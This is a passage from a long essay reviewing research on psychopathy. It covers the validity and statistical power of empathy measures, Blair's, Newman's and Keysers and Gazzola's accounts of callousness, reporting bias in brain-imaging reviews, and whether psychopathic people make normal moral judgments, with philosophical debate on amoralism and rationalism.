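A null result is informative only if the test measures what it is supposed to measure. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test has been one of the most popular measures of cognitive empathy, but psychologists now disagree about whether it measures any social ability. In *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) say that its scores are unlikely to be valid and that researchers should stop using it. They were replying to Murphy and Hall (2024), who had argued that poor reporting of a test's validity is not the same as poor validity, and that the scores are broadly valid as a measure of recognizing emotion.

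If Higgins and colleagues are right, results from the test do not show whether psychopathic people have normal or impaired empathy. This does not undermine the finding by Song and colleagues, which held up when they kept only tasks that clearly require working out another person's mental state and telling it apart from one's own. Larsen and colleagues also acknowledge the problem, and add that many of the studies they reviewed used improvised tests of unknown quality.

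Even a valid test can be too noisy to reveal a real correlation. Suppose callousness and lack of empathy correlate at .3, but only 70% of the variation in callousness ratings and 50% of the variation in test scores reflects lasting differences between people, the rest being error. Researchers would then observe a correlation of .3 × √(.7 × .5), or about .18, and a study of 87 people would detect it less than 40% of the time.

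Questionnaires, by contrast, can make a relation look too strong. Someone who agrees on a psychopathy questionnaire that other people's troubles don't bother him will probably disagree on an empathy questionnaire that he often feels sorry for people. The two answers correlate because the items measure nearly the same thing. In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, Shukla and Upadhyay (2025) found one of the larger correlations in this literature, −.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy, in studies of healthy volunteers that used questionnaires for both. When Campos and colleagues split their results by type of measure, the correlations for the affective facet were medium or large on questionnaires but mostly negligible on performance tests.

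The result for meanness, the callous dimension in the newer three-part models of psychopathy, held up better. On performance tests, meanness still had a moderate relation to affective empathy and a negligible one to cognitive empathy. This is what the standard picture predicts, and it can't be the result of people answering similar questions the same way on two questionnaires, because empathy was measured by performance.

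Questionnaires may also be better evidence about kindness than about empathic ability. Shukla and Upadhyay cite a meta-analysis showing that people's reports of their own empathy reflect how motivated they are to empathize more than how good they are at it. Kindness depends on that motivation. A man who could share your grief if he tried, but never wants to, would do well on a laboratory test and still not be kind. Although psychopathic people may lie, there is some reason to believe those who admit to caring little, because a liar who wants to seem nice would exaggerate his empathy.

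Green, a forensic psychologist, defends the concept in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, a 2026 article for The Conversation. She accepts the 89% figure but attributes it to the tests, which she considers too narrow to capture how people treat one another when they have something to gain. In her view, a person with psychopathy may have some basic empathy and "be able to completely switch it off" when it gets in the way.

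This could be true, but as it stands it would explain away any null result. To be useful, the idea has to predict where the deficit will appear, for instance when helping is costly or when nobody is watching. Green also points out that the PCL-R helps predict who will reoffend. That is a weak defense here because several PCL-R items record past offending, which would predict future offending even if the person's feelings made no difference.

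### Conversations and daily life

Some researchers have begun to study empathy outside laboratory tests. *Empathy in psychopathy* (Burghart, 2026) describes a study in New Zealand in which 41 pairs of people talked for six minutes at a time about major good and bad events in their lives, while sensors recorded their heart rate and their skin's sweat response. Afterward they watched recordings of the conversations and rated, moment by moment, how strong their own and their partner's emotions had been. Participants with more psychopathic traits shared their partner's emotions less but were no less accurate about what their partner felt.

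This fits the standard picture and extends it to ordinary conversation. However, weak emotional sharing was most closely tied to self-centered impulsivity, not coldheartedness, which is nearer to a lack of kindness. Coldheartedness was associated with weaker physiological synchrony, meaning that the two people's bodies responded less in step. The study had only 82 participants, so its finding of normal accuracy has the same weakness as the null results in the Larsen review. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection* notes that the study had low power and needs repeating.

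Studies of daily life give less support to the standard picture. In *Socioaffective Dynamics of Psychopathy in Daily Life*, Vize and colleagues (2026) recruited two groups, of 142 and 159 people, with more psychopathic traits than usual. Participants repeatedly reported their feelings and social interactions during their daily lives, producing thousands of observations in each group. The researchers registered their plan in advance so that they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. People with more psychopathic traits felt more hostile, but the variety of their emotions was normal. Their traits also rarely changed how feelings and social encounters affected each other.

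Those results would be hard to explain if psychopathic people were emotionally shallow in general. In *One Step Beyond*, a published comment on the study, Garofalo, Delvecchio and Mazzeschi (2025) say that traditional theories may need revision. Another comment, *Practical Contributions of Psychopathy Research*, stresses that the traits explained little about people's momentary feelings and behavior, and limits the conclusion to people who are not in prison.

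The results are less direct evidence about kindness, because someone can feel hurt by a rude remark and cheered by a compliment without caring about the person who made it. The participants also described their own behavior, and the people affected by it might have described it differently. *The Value of Behavioral and Interpersonal Information as an Addition to Self-Reports*, a third comment, recommends asking those people.

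### How much of the argument survives?

One possibility is that the diagnosis is a poor marker of missing concern. Burghart and Mier found a correlation of −.29 between psychopathy and empathic concern. If scores follow a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, in roughly the top 2%, has about a 7% chance of being in the bottom 2% for empathic concern. This is three times the usual chance, but the great majority of highly psychopathic people would not be among the least concerned, and more than a quarter would have above-average concern. If the true correlation is only −.1, the 7% falls to under 4%.

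We therefore cannot use psychopathy scores to work out how many people lack concern, and a high score is weak evidence that any particular person does. In the previous section, we calculated that a city of a million would have well over a thousand very callous people with high IQs, but that figure counts people with high scores, not people without concern.

Premise 1 can be true without a good diagnosis, as long as some capable people care very little about others, whatever their checklist scores. Ranking people by how much they care can't show that such people exist, because someone would rank lowest even in a group where everyone cared a great deal. How people act when kindness requires a sacrifice is better evidence. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* cites a meta-analysis of personality and prosocial behavior, meaning actions that benefit others, often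 at some sacrifice to oneself. Psychopathy was one of the traits most strongly linked to less prosocial behavior. Impulsiveness or distrust might explain part of that link, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people high in psychopathy care about others as much as anyone else does.

A small average deficit is a bigger problem for the later steps of the argument. Studies have found a modest shortfall in feeling and probably a smaller one in understanding, with a great deal of overlap between people with psychopathy and everyone else. If psychopathy removed only concern, that would suggest that concern depends on some part of the mind that reasoning doesn't need. But the pattern in these studies could come from a missing component, a general disadvantage or a lack of practice, so anyone arguing that concern has its own source would need other evidence.

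If Larsen is right about empathy, the argument could get stronger. Perhaps many of these people can feel for others about as well as anyone can, and treat them badly regardless. Then the capacity for empathy, like intelligence, would not guarantee kindness. But the same null results would appear if the checklist mostly picks out disorganized repeat offenders who care about others roughly as much as their neighbors do, and in that case the results would not be evidence for premise 1. Only studies that measure both empathy and kindness that requires some sacrifice in the same people could distinguish these possibilities.

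## What is missing when concern for others is missing?

Callous people might lack some part of the mind that others have, or they might have every part but use one of them less. The argument depends on concern having causes of its own, so it matters which is true. Researchers have proposed three main accounts. James Blair thinks other people's distress has too little effect on psychopathic people to teach them not to cause it. Joseph Newman thinks they miss emotional information while concentrating on a goal. Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola think they can empathize but seldom do unless prompted.

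### Learning from another person's distress

Blair's account starts with ordinary learning from punishment. Suppose a three-year-old hits another child to get a toy truck, and the other child cries. Most children find a crying face unpleasant, so the crying works as punishment. After a few episodes, the idea of hitting becomes unpleasant too, and the child holds back even when no adult is in the room.

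Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, argues that a victim's distress is better than a smack at teaching a child that hitting is bad. The distress comes straight after the act, nearly every time, whereas a smack comes only when a parent is around to give it. A child who gets smacked a lot may instead learn to fear the parent.

A child who is little affected by sad and frightened faces doesn't learn from them to avoid hurting others. Blair traces the weak effect to the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain that helps us learn which things and actions lead to bad results. He cites evidence that psychopathic people have weaker bodily reactions to sad and fearful faces, and that children with psychopathic tendencies are worse at recognizing these expressions. He also cites a finding that parenting that appeals to empathy reduces bad behavior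 in most children, but not in those with the emotional traits of psychopathy.

The weakness seems to extend beyond faces. When experimenters counted down the seconds to an electric shock, psychopathic offenders sweated less than other offenders and began sweating later. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* reports that highly psychopathic criminals developed little bodily fear of a face that signaled something unpleasant. The response was weakest in those who scored highest on the affective facet, which is good support for Blair's account.

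Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, tested how 19 psychopathic people and a comparison group of 21 learned from gains and losses. Eight numbers each appeared on a screen ten times, and participants chose whether to press a key. Pressing for four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. The psychopathic group pressed for losing numbers more often. The size of the reward affected both groups' choices, but the size of the loss affected only the comparison group's.

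*Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, a later study using the same task, did not replicate this pattern. It compared non-offenders with two groups of violent offenders, one with psychopathy and one without. The size of the loss had no detectable effect on errors in any group, including the non-offenders. Both groups of offenders tended to make more errors than the non-offenders, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Poor learning from losses may therefore be associated with violent offending in general.

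These experiments also don't test kindness directly, because a participant's loss of 2,000 points doesn't distress anyone else. If psychopathic people learn badly from every kind of punishment, they will hurt others, but they will also keep making choices that hurt themselves, which would make them poor examples of intelligence without kindness.

Whether Blair's account describes a detachable part depends on where the fault lies. He considers three possibilities: the amygdala might receive too weak a signal that something bad has happened, its cells might respond too weakly to that signal, or they might be poor at forming associations. He doubts that research will distinguish these soon. If only the signal from other people's distress were weak, a person could be prudent and callous, and that signal would be a detachable part. If the cells were poor at forming associations, prudence would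 be impaired too.

The account is also better at explaining why people avoid causing harm than why they help. A man who dislikes the sound of crying has a reason not to hit anyone, but if he hears a stranger crying, he can get the same relief by closing the window as by helping.

### Attention to a goal

On Newman's account, psychopathic people can respond to punishment and to other people's emotions, but fail to notice them when pursuing something else. Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, tested this with 60 prisoners playing for money. In one condition, participants could win money by responding to the right stimuli and lose it by responding to the wrong ones. In the other, they could only lose money, so avoiding losses was their only goal. Psychopathic prisoners responded to the wrong stimuli more often than other prisoners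 in the first condition, but did about as well in the second. If they didn't mind punishment, they should have done badly in both.

The task that Blair and colleagues used in 2004 mixed gains with losses, as Newman and Kosson's first condition did, so its result fits either account.

Newman also devised a card game in which the chance of winning starts high and falls by 10 percentage points every ten cards. A sensible player stops when the losses mount up. Psychopathic adults do badly at this, and so do children with psychopathic tendencies. In his chapter, Blair adds that the children cope well if the change is sudden and obvious, but the adults have trouble even then. If kindness and intelligence share a source, we should expect callous people to have faults of judgment, and this is one. Newman's account offers a common cause for the poor judgment and the callousness. A man intent on what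 he wants doesn't take in other things, such as his losses at cards or the fear of a stranger he is robbing.

Some evidence from faces supports the attention account. Children with psychopathic traits are better at recognizing fear when told to look at the eyes, as *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* describes. But the same paper argues that attention to the eyes can't explain everything, because psychopathic people also have trouble recognizing fear in voices and written statements. Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues (2017), in *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment*, found that a fearful face did not speed up attention in people with elevated psychopathic traits. This inattention to fear could equally be the cause or the result of fear affecting them little.

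If Newman is right, callous people lack no part of the mind that is specific to concern, since attention serves every kind of thinking. His account also predicts that they will be kinder when they attend to another person's distress. That is hard to believe of the worst cases. A blackmailer, for example, watches his victim's fear closely to judge whether the threat is working, and still carries on.

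### Able to empathize, but not inclined to

Keysers and Gazzola distinguish the ability to empathize from the propensity to empathize, meaning how readily a person does so without being asked. They worked on the experiment that best illustrates this distinction, reported in Meffert and colleagues' *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013). The researchers scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls. Participants first watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. They were told to watch as they would a favorite film, according to *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, TherapyToronto's repost of the press release. The researchers later asked them to feel with the people in the films, and also had them experience similar touches themselves.

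In most people, watching someone being touched activates some of the same brain regions as being touched. In one study, this activity was weaker in the psychopathic group than in the comparison group when participants simply watched films of people being touched. The difference was much smaller when the researchers asked participants to feel with the people in the films.

Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, found much the same for unpleasant emotion in general. They scanned 67 offenders on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, while they looked at pictures of subjects such as snakes, dead bodies and people crying. On some trials participants just watched, and on others they tried to strengthen or weaken their feelings. When just watching, the high scorers had weaker responses than the others in several brain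 regions. When they tried to strengthen their feelings, no region responded less than in the other groups, and their responses were about as strong as those of low scorers who were just watching. Effort alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because trying to strengthen a feeling produced more activity in several emotion-related regions than trying to weaken one, which also takes effort.

Neither study is large enough to show that the ability is fully normal. With groups of 18 and 26, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least nearly 0.9 standard deviations. That is more than twice the average gap in affective empathy that Campos and colleagues found between people high and low in psychopathy, so a moderate gap could easily have remained after the instruction. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the usual interpretation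 of Meffert's results "somewhat speculative" because the results consist only of brain activity.

There is similar evidence about understanding other people's points of view. The Atlantic's *How Psychopaths See the World* (2018) describes an experiment that Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers ran with 106 male prisoners in Connecticut. Genetic Literacy Project reports that 22 of the prisoners met the threshold for psychopathy, 28 were clearly below it and the rest fell in between. Each prisoner saw a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure facing one wall. He had to say how many dots he could see, or how many the figure could see.

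People are usually slower to count the dots they can see when the figure sees a different number, which suggests that they take in its view without meaning to. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were slowed less by this difference, yet they could report the figure's view accurately when asked to. Prisoners who were less affected by the figure's view also had more assault charges. In a Yale press release on Medical Xpress (2018), Baskin-Sommers said that psychopathic people seem able to consider others' thoughts, but only when a specific goal requires it.

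Psychologists disagree about what the dot task measures. *Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?* and *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* both question whether it shows automatic perspective taking; the second tested children and adults. A figure facing a wall points at it like an arrow, so it may slow people down by drawing their eyes to that wall. If so, the high scorers were just better at ignoring a distraction, and the result supports Newman's account more than the propensity account.

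### Why the difference between ability and propensity matters

If the propensity account is right, a mind could be fully able to empathize and still not care. Imagine a landlord who has left a tenant without heating in January. If a researcher asked him to imagine her evenings in the flat, he could do it vividly and might even feel sorry for her. Without being asked, he thinks only about the cost of a new boiler. He would do well on most tests of empathy, because people taking them are prompted to empathize.

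The ability may even help him do harm. When he wants the tenant to accept a rent increase, he has a reason to work out what she fears, and he can stop thinking about her once she has signed.

But the account doesn't explain why callous people are less inclined to empathize. Essi Viding, a psychologist who studies callous children, told The Atlantic that the interesting question about Drayton's result is why psychopathic people don't take others' perspectives automatically. Perhaps most people empathize without prompting because other people matter to them. If so, saying that callous people have a low propensity to empathize is mostly another way of saying that they don't care about others.

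Some results suggest that asking isn't always enough. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, including 37 with PCL-R scores of 30 or more. The prisoners looked at pictures of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. The high scorers' brain activity was typical when they imagined their own pain but unusual when they imagined someone else's. Across all the prisoners, higher scores on Factor 1 went with weaker responses in the amygdala and the insula, a region that is active when people feel pain or see others in it. The high scorers had an average IQ of 103, so low intelligence doesn't explain their results.

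*Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* reports a similar result from scalp recordings of brain activity in 100 female students. More callous students had weaker brain responses to pictures of injuries when they imagined someone else's pain, but not when they imagined their own.

Different instructions may explain why Decety's result conflicts with Meffert's. Meffert and colleagues told people to feel with the person in the film. Decety and colleagues told them to imagine an accident happening to someone else, which people can do without feeling anything. Callous people may respond only when explicitly asked to feel. This explanation was proposed after the fact, so it deserves little weight until one study gives both instructions to the same people.

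A second difficulty is that some psychopathic people are worse at understanding others' emotions even when they try. PsyPost describes research in which prisoners were asked to identify the emotion of a person whose face was hidden. Those with high levels of psychopathy had trouble identifying fear, happiness and sadness. A reluctance to empathize without prompting can't fully explain this, because the task prompted them. But years of such reluctance might have left them with too little practice to do it well.

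### What brain scans can and can't add

The usual claims from brain scans are that psychopathic people have a small or underactive amygdala and an abnormal ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes. In Blair's model, the amygdala estimates how good or bad an outcome would be, and the orbitofrontal cortex uses that estimate to choose between actions. Injuries to these regions provide separate evidence.

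Nummenmaa and colleagues (2021) report some of the better evidence for a structural difference. Psychopathic offenders had less dense gray matter in the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the insula. So did members of the public with stronger affective traits of psychopathy, which makes it less likely that prison or a violent past explains the result. But when shown scenes of violence, the psychopathic offenders responded more strongly in these areas than other people did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the areas are underactive.

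The wider literature is much less consistent than it appears in summaries. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) collected 38 studies that compared brain structure with scores on the PCL-R or its short version. They counted how many of the results were null, both in these studies and among those cited in 45 reviews of this research.

| Brain area | Null results in the original studies | Null results cited in reviews |
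|---|---|---|
| All areas | 507 of 791 (64%) | 90 of 1,001 (9%) |
| Amygdala | 6 of 13 (46%) | 3 of 116 (3%) |

If reviewers had cited null and significant amygdala results equally often, about 54 of the 116 would have been null. The significant results were also inconsistent. Four were reductions in volume, one was an enlargement, one was a difference in shape and one was a nonlinear relation.

Larsen led the review of empathy and also worked on this count. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, he draws a sweeping conclusion from the imaging research, that there is no reliable evidence linking psychopathy to brain abnormalities "of any kind". He suggests that drug use, medication or head injuries might explain the scattered positive results, and adds that 19 of the 45 reviews reported no null results.

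His criticism of the reviews is convincing, but the count doesn't show that psychopathic brains are normal. If there were no real differences and no bias, about 40 of the 791 comparisons would be significant by chance, but 284 were. One study supplied 130 of those, though 32% of the remaining comparisons are still significant without it. Selective publication and flexible analysis could account for many of the significant results. But small studies would also miss many real but modest differences, as with the tests of empathy.

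Despite this, it is easy to find summaries that are more confident than the original scans justify. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, one of the 45 reviews, concludes that abnormalities in the brain's emotional systems appear to be associated with core psychopathic features. Of the 81 structural effects it cited, 78 were positive. *The amygdala–insula–medial prefrontal cortex–lateral prefrontal cortex pathway and its disorders* says amygdala dysfunction is still accepted as a major defining feature of psychopathy.

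Brain studies don't reliably find low amygdala activity in psychopathic people either. Shane and Groat found no difference in amygdala activity between people with high psychopathy scores and other participants. In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, the psychopathic participants had larger amygdala responses than controls. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* reports that violent offenders with higher psychopathy scores had stronger amygdala responses to cues they had learned to associate with something unpleasant, but that the cues restrained their behavior less. If that result is right, a psychopathic person's brain responds to the warning, but this has little influence on what he does.

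Even a perfectly consistent difference in brain structure would not prove that something was missing from the start. Muscles shrink when people don't use them, and a brain region that is rarely used for a certain task might also develop differently.

### A missing module, a low setting or a habit of attention?

The idea that people with psychopathy lack a module for responding to others' feelings fits the evidence worst. Without the module, they should be unable to respond however hard they tried, but in two of the experiments a simple instruction removed much or all of the measurable difference. Psychopathy also varies by degree, which would be odd if it came from having or lacking a single part.

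A habit of attention is a better explanation, because it accounts for why callous people respond more when someone tells them what to attend to, and why they also miss signs that they are losing money. But it doesn't easily explain their trouble with frightened voices, or how the blackmailer can watch fear closely and carry on. The habit itself also needs explaining. People tend to look at what matters to them, so someone who cares little about others would probably develop the habit anyway.

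The explanation that fits best is that other people's distress influences what callous people notice, learn and do, but less than it does for most people. The evidence for this is far from strong. If it is right, callous people would respond weakly to distress by default and more strongly when asked to, and callousness would vary by degree. Their habits of attention would result partly from giving distress less weight.

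The idea that callous people have a "low setting" for concern can be made to fit almost any result, so it needs a test that it could fail. Suppose researchers paid callous people for six months to notice other people's distress. If their lack of concern is mainly a habit of attention, they should go on being kinder after the payments stop. If the setting is low, they should become good at spotting distress but remain unwilling to give up much to relieve it.

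What is missing may differ from person to person. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* suggests that the emotional problems in psychopathy may come from several processes and not "a single underlying deficit". Some people may be callous because other people's distress barely affects them, and others because they seldom pay attention to anything but what they want. Averaging the two groups together would seem to show a mild form of each problem.

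A low setting would support a weaker version of the claim that concern has its own causes than a missing module would. General intelligence could bring the ability to understand other people's feelings, and perhaps to share them, while something else determined how much weight a person gives them. That weight would be less separate from intelligence if it also applied to a person's own future losses. The card game suggests that callous people give those losses too little weight as well. If so, the setting isn't specific to kindness, and people with a low setting will tend to plan badly too.

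## Do people who lack concern still know right from wrong?

People high in psychopathy mostly know right from wrong, as far as psychologists can measure. They judge moral questions much as other people do, though they seem to give slightly less weight to harm to others.

The question matters because some philosophers think that reasoning can motivate people to act morally as well as tell them what is right. If anyone who thinks clearly enough will see that cruelty is wrong, and seeing this always brings some motive to avoid it, then an intelligent mind could become kind just by thinking. A person who reasons well and judges correctly but doesn't care would be a counterexample.

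### Moral rules and conventional ones

Psychologists call a rule conventional if an authority could cancel it and moral if it would hold anyway. The owner of a smart restaurant could let customers wear pajamas, for example, but couldn't make it fine to hit the waiter. Children as young as three can tell the difference, as Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014). They accept talking in class if the teacher allows it, but they think pulling hair is wrong whatever the teacher says.

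In 1995, James Blair compared ten psychopathic inmates with ten non-psychopaths on this task. The psychopathic group distinguished less between the two kinds of rule. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions, but they tended to treat conventions as moral rules, saying that none of the acts would be acceptable even with permission. Levy gives the usual explanation, which is that someone who doesn't empathize with victims won't see their suffering as a reason that no authority can override, so hitting people and talking in class are both merely against the rules.

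Philosophers have relied heavily on this experiment, but it is too small and ambiguous to support much. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, points out that only six of the ten psychopathic men failed to draw the distinction in the usual way. He adds that men locked in a psychiatric institution have an obvious motive to sound strict. Blair's own follow-up studies, one with adults and one with children, did not fully reproduce the result. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, notes that the original had 1,723 citations by May 2019, while the follow-ups had only 346 and 163.

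*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) reports a larger and better-controlled test. The researchers gave 109 offenders a forced-choice version of the task, which made it harder to look good by calling everything seriously wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, but IQ and some facets of psychopathy did. The sample gave the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .27, so they could easily have missed a weaker one, but they should have noticed if psychopathic people could not make the distinction.

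Sackris argues that people judge moral questions with the same abilities they use for other questions, which would explain the IQ result. He reviews brain research that has found no region or network devoted to moral judgment, and concludes that nobody could lose moral judgment while keeping the rest of their reasoning. If he is right, moral knowledge comes with intelligence, and any gap between intelligence and kindness must arise after a person has judged what is right.

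### Verdicts on dilemmas

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men on 21 dilemmas. In some, you could save several people by acting at a distance, for example by flipping a switch that diverts a runaway trolley toward one person. In others, you would have to use your hands, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. All three groups were more willing to act at a distance, and they did not differ significantly on either type of dilemma.

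The title of Cima and colleagues' paper claims more than their experiment established. Participants answered the question "Would you X?", and what people would do can differ from what they judge to be right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy and colleagues, 2013) reports such a difference. Cima and colleagues have better evidence of moral knowledge from a second questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. The three groups had similar scores.

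The claim that psychopaths "don't care" also goes beyond the data. The psychopathic offenders' stress hormones did not rise significantly under pressure, which is some evidence of muted emotion, but the experiment did not measure whether they minded doing wrong. People with normal moral judgment can also behave badly because of poor self-control. An addict who steals from his mother may know it is wrong and hate himself for it, and 64% of the psychopathic offenders had a diagnosis of substance abuse.

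The groups were also small, so the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the psychopathic and healthy men only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Only seven of the psychopathic offenders had IQ scores available, and these averaged 82, so the men are poor examples of high intelligence without kindness. If anything, the results suggest that people don't need high intelligence to give ordinary answers to moral questions.

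*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies covering 4,376 people and found a correlation of .14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. With a correlation that weak, someone in the more psychopathic half of a population has about a 54% chance of being in the half with more unusual judgments. The true correlation may be even weaker, because it was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

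The .14 also combines conflicting results. In four samples from a single paper by Kahane and colleagues, all using the same psychopathy questionnaire, the correlations between psychopathy and willingness to sacrifice one person to save several were .29, .22, −.05 and −.33. Marshall and colleagues counted that willingness as unusual judgment, in line with earlier research. But many moral philosophers think it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, so a psychopathic person who agrees may be indifferent to the victim or may have reasoned correctly that saving more lives is better.

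Some of the studies instead asked people to rank the reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife. The overall correlation with psychopathy was .10 and not significant. But on the most common measure, people high in psychopathy gave less priority to general ethical principles (−.22) and slightly more to self-interest (.11).

### Knowing that it's wrong and knowing how wrong it is

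A yes-or-no test of whether an act is wrong could miss what is different about callous people. In a 2020 paper, Larsen argues that someone with weak feelings should still get the basic verdict right. Just as a person with blurred vision can still see a truck in the road, a person who is only slightly bothered by bullying can still tell that it is wrong. The difference should be in how wrong it seems to them, which Larsen says nobody had tested directly.

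A second analysis by Marshall and colleagues comes close to such a test. It covers studies that asked people how much different considerations matter when they judge whether something is wrong. People high in psychopathy gave less weight to harm (r = −.26), fairness (−.17), purity (−.15) and authority (−.14). The correlation with loyalty to one's group (−.07) was not significant. Harm had the largest correlation, as you would expect if other people's suffering matters less to people high in psychopathy, but it was not significantly larger than the others.

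Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, suspect that the standard dilemmas hide a real difference because they test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. When Cardinale and Marsh asked separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, psychopathy did affect people's judgments. A callous man may have learned as a child that punching people is wrong without ever quite understanding why it is bad to frighten them.

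A psychopathic person may also know what other people consider wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that tried to separate personal standards from knowledge of society's standards. Some participants said whether they found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic people simply misunderstood what society condemns, psychopathy should have been equally related to both sets of answers. The results suggested that both a weaker grasp of society's standards and different personal standards play a part.

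The different personal standards are stronger evidence that kindness is separable from intelligence. An intelligent person can correct a false belief about what society condemns by paying attention, but he can learn any amount about other people's standards without having to adopt them.

### The amoralist

Philosophers call someone an "amoralist" if they sincerely judge an act to be wrong but have no motive to avoid it. Externalists think such a person could exist. On their view, whether a moral judgment motivates you depends on what else you want. David Brink defended this position in 1986. Internalists think a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation, even if other motives outweigh it. Michael Smith (1994) defends a more cautious version, in which a person who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

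Psychopaths look like real amoralists, but an internalist can deny, roughly as Smith does, that they sincerely judge anything to be wrong. Cleckley compared one of his patients to a colorblind man who can repeat the words without realizing what he is missing. A colorblind driver stops at red lights because he knows that red is at the top. Perhaps a psychopath similarly uses the word "wrong" correctly because he knows what other people condemn.

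Another philosopher, Jesse Prinz, makes the same point with a thought experiment about a mind that can only reason. As Larsen describes it, a woman named Mary grows up alone without moral feelings, then shuts herself in her study to read the great moral philosophers. She learns that some want to maximize pleasure and others want principles everyone could follow. Prinz thinks Mary doesn't truly believe killing is wrong until the thought of it disturbs her.

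Whether Prinz is right makes little difference here. Either Mary believes that killing is wrong and isn't moved by that belief, or she has read and reasoned without forming a moral belief at all. Either way, her reading and reasoning haven't made her kind. Internalism alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an intelligent mind will care about anyone, because it doesn't imply that intelligence leads to sincere moral judgment.

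Moral rationalism would offer that assurance, because it holds that moral requirements are requirements of reason. In *Michael Smith, Rationalism, And The Moral Psychology Of Psychopathy*, Zarpentine separates three rationalist claims. The practicality requirement is the link between judgment and motivation that Smith defends. The conceptual claim is that a moral requirement is, by definition, something reason requires of everyone. The substantive claim is that reason does require the things we call moral. If fully rational amoralists exist, the substantive claim is false, and anyone who still accepted the conceptual claim would have to conclude that nothing is morally required. Zarpentine thinks we may do better to give up rationalism and keep morality.

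In 2002, Shaun Nichols used psychopaths as evidence against rationalism. He argued that they reason well enough but fail to separate moral from conventional rules because they lack the right feelings, and concluded that moral judgment depends on feeling. He relied on Blair's result, which now looks unreliable. But a critic of rationalism can use the newer results just as well. If psychopathic people judge normally and still don't care, they can reason their way to a moral judgment without being motivated to act on it. Rationalists therefore need to find a flaw in psychopathic people's reasoning.

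### Do callous people reason badly about their own lives?

Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that psychopathic people have impaired practical reason, the kind we use to decide what to do. If so, rationalists can explain psychopathic people's moral failings as well as those who blame a lack of feeling can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that the evidence cited against rationalism is compatible with it.

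The reply is stronger than it may sound. Suppose a man on parole says he most wants to live with his daughter again, but then steals a bag of tools from an unlocked van, sells them for $80 and is sent back to prison. If his own future has so little influence on what he does, his indifference to the van's owner is poor evidence of what a rational person would care about, just as a drunk's mistakes at arithmetic are poor evidence about numbers. One fault might explain both failures, because prudence and kindness both require you to act on misery you don't feel, whether it is your own next year or someone else's, which you will never feel.

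As the card game showed, psychopathic adults keep gambling after a sensible player would stop. But the PCL-R gives points for bad planning, so researchers who recruit high scorers will recruit bad planners whether or not bad planning is related to callousness. A fair test needs people who score high on Factor 1 but low on the impulsive Factor 2. If Maibom is right about the cause, callous people with orderly lives should be very rare, or should plan worse than they appear to.

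There is little evidence on whether the two factors of psychopathy relate differently to moral judgment. Marshall and colleagues found little sign of a difference, but they say their analysis was probably too weak to detect one. Cima and colleagues had factor scores for only 15 offenders. They found a correlation of −.02 between each factor and answers to the hands-on dilemmas, but with so few people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.5 to .5.

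The most suggestive result comes from an unpublished dissertation by Pennuto (2007), which Marshall and colleagues describe. Offenders appealed to advanced moral reasons less often if they scored higher on the interpersonal, lifestyle and antisocial facets, but more often if they scored higher on the affective facet. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that callousness comes from bad reasoning. But the study had only 29 participants, and the affective facet was associated with slightly lower IQ in the much larger meta-analysis described earlier. *Rational, emotional, or both?* also found that the four facets are linked to moral decisions in different directions, which could explain why studies of total scores disagree so much.

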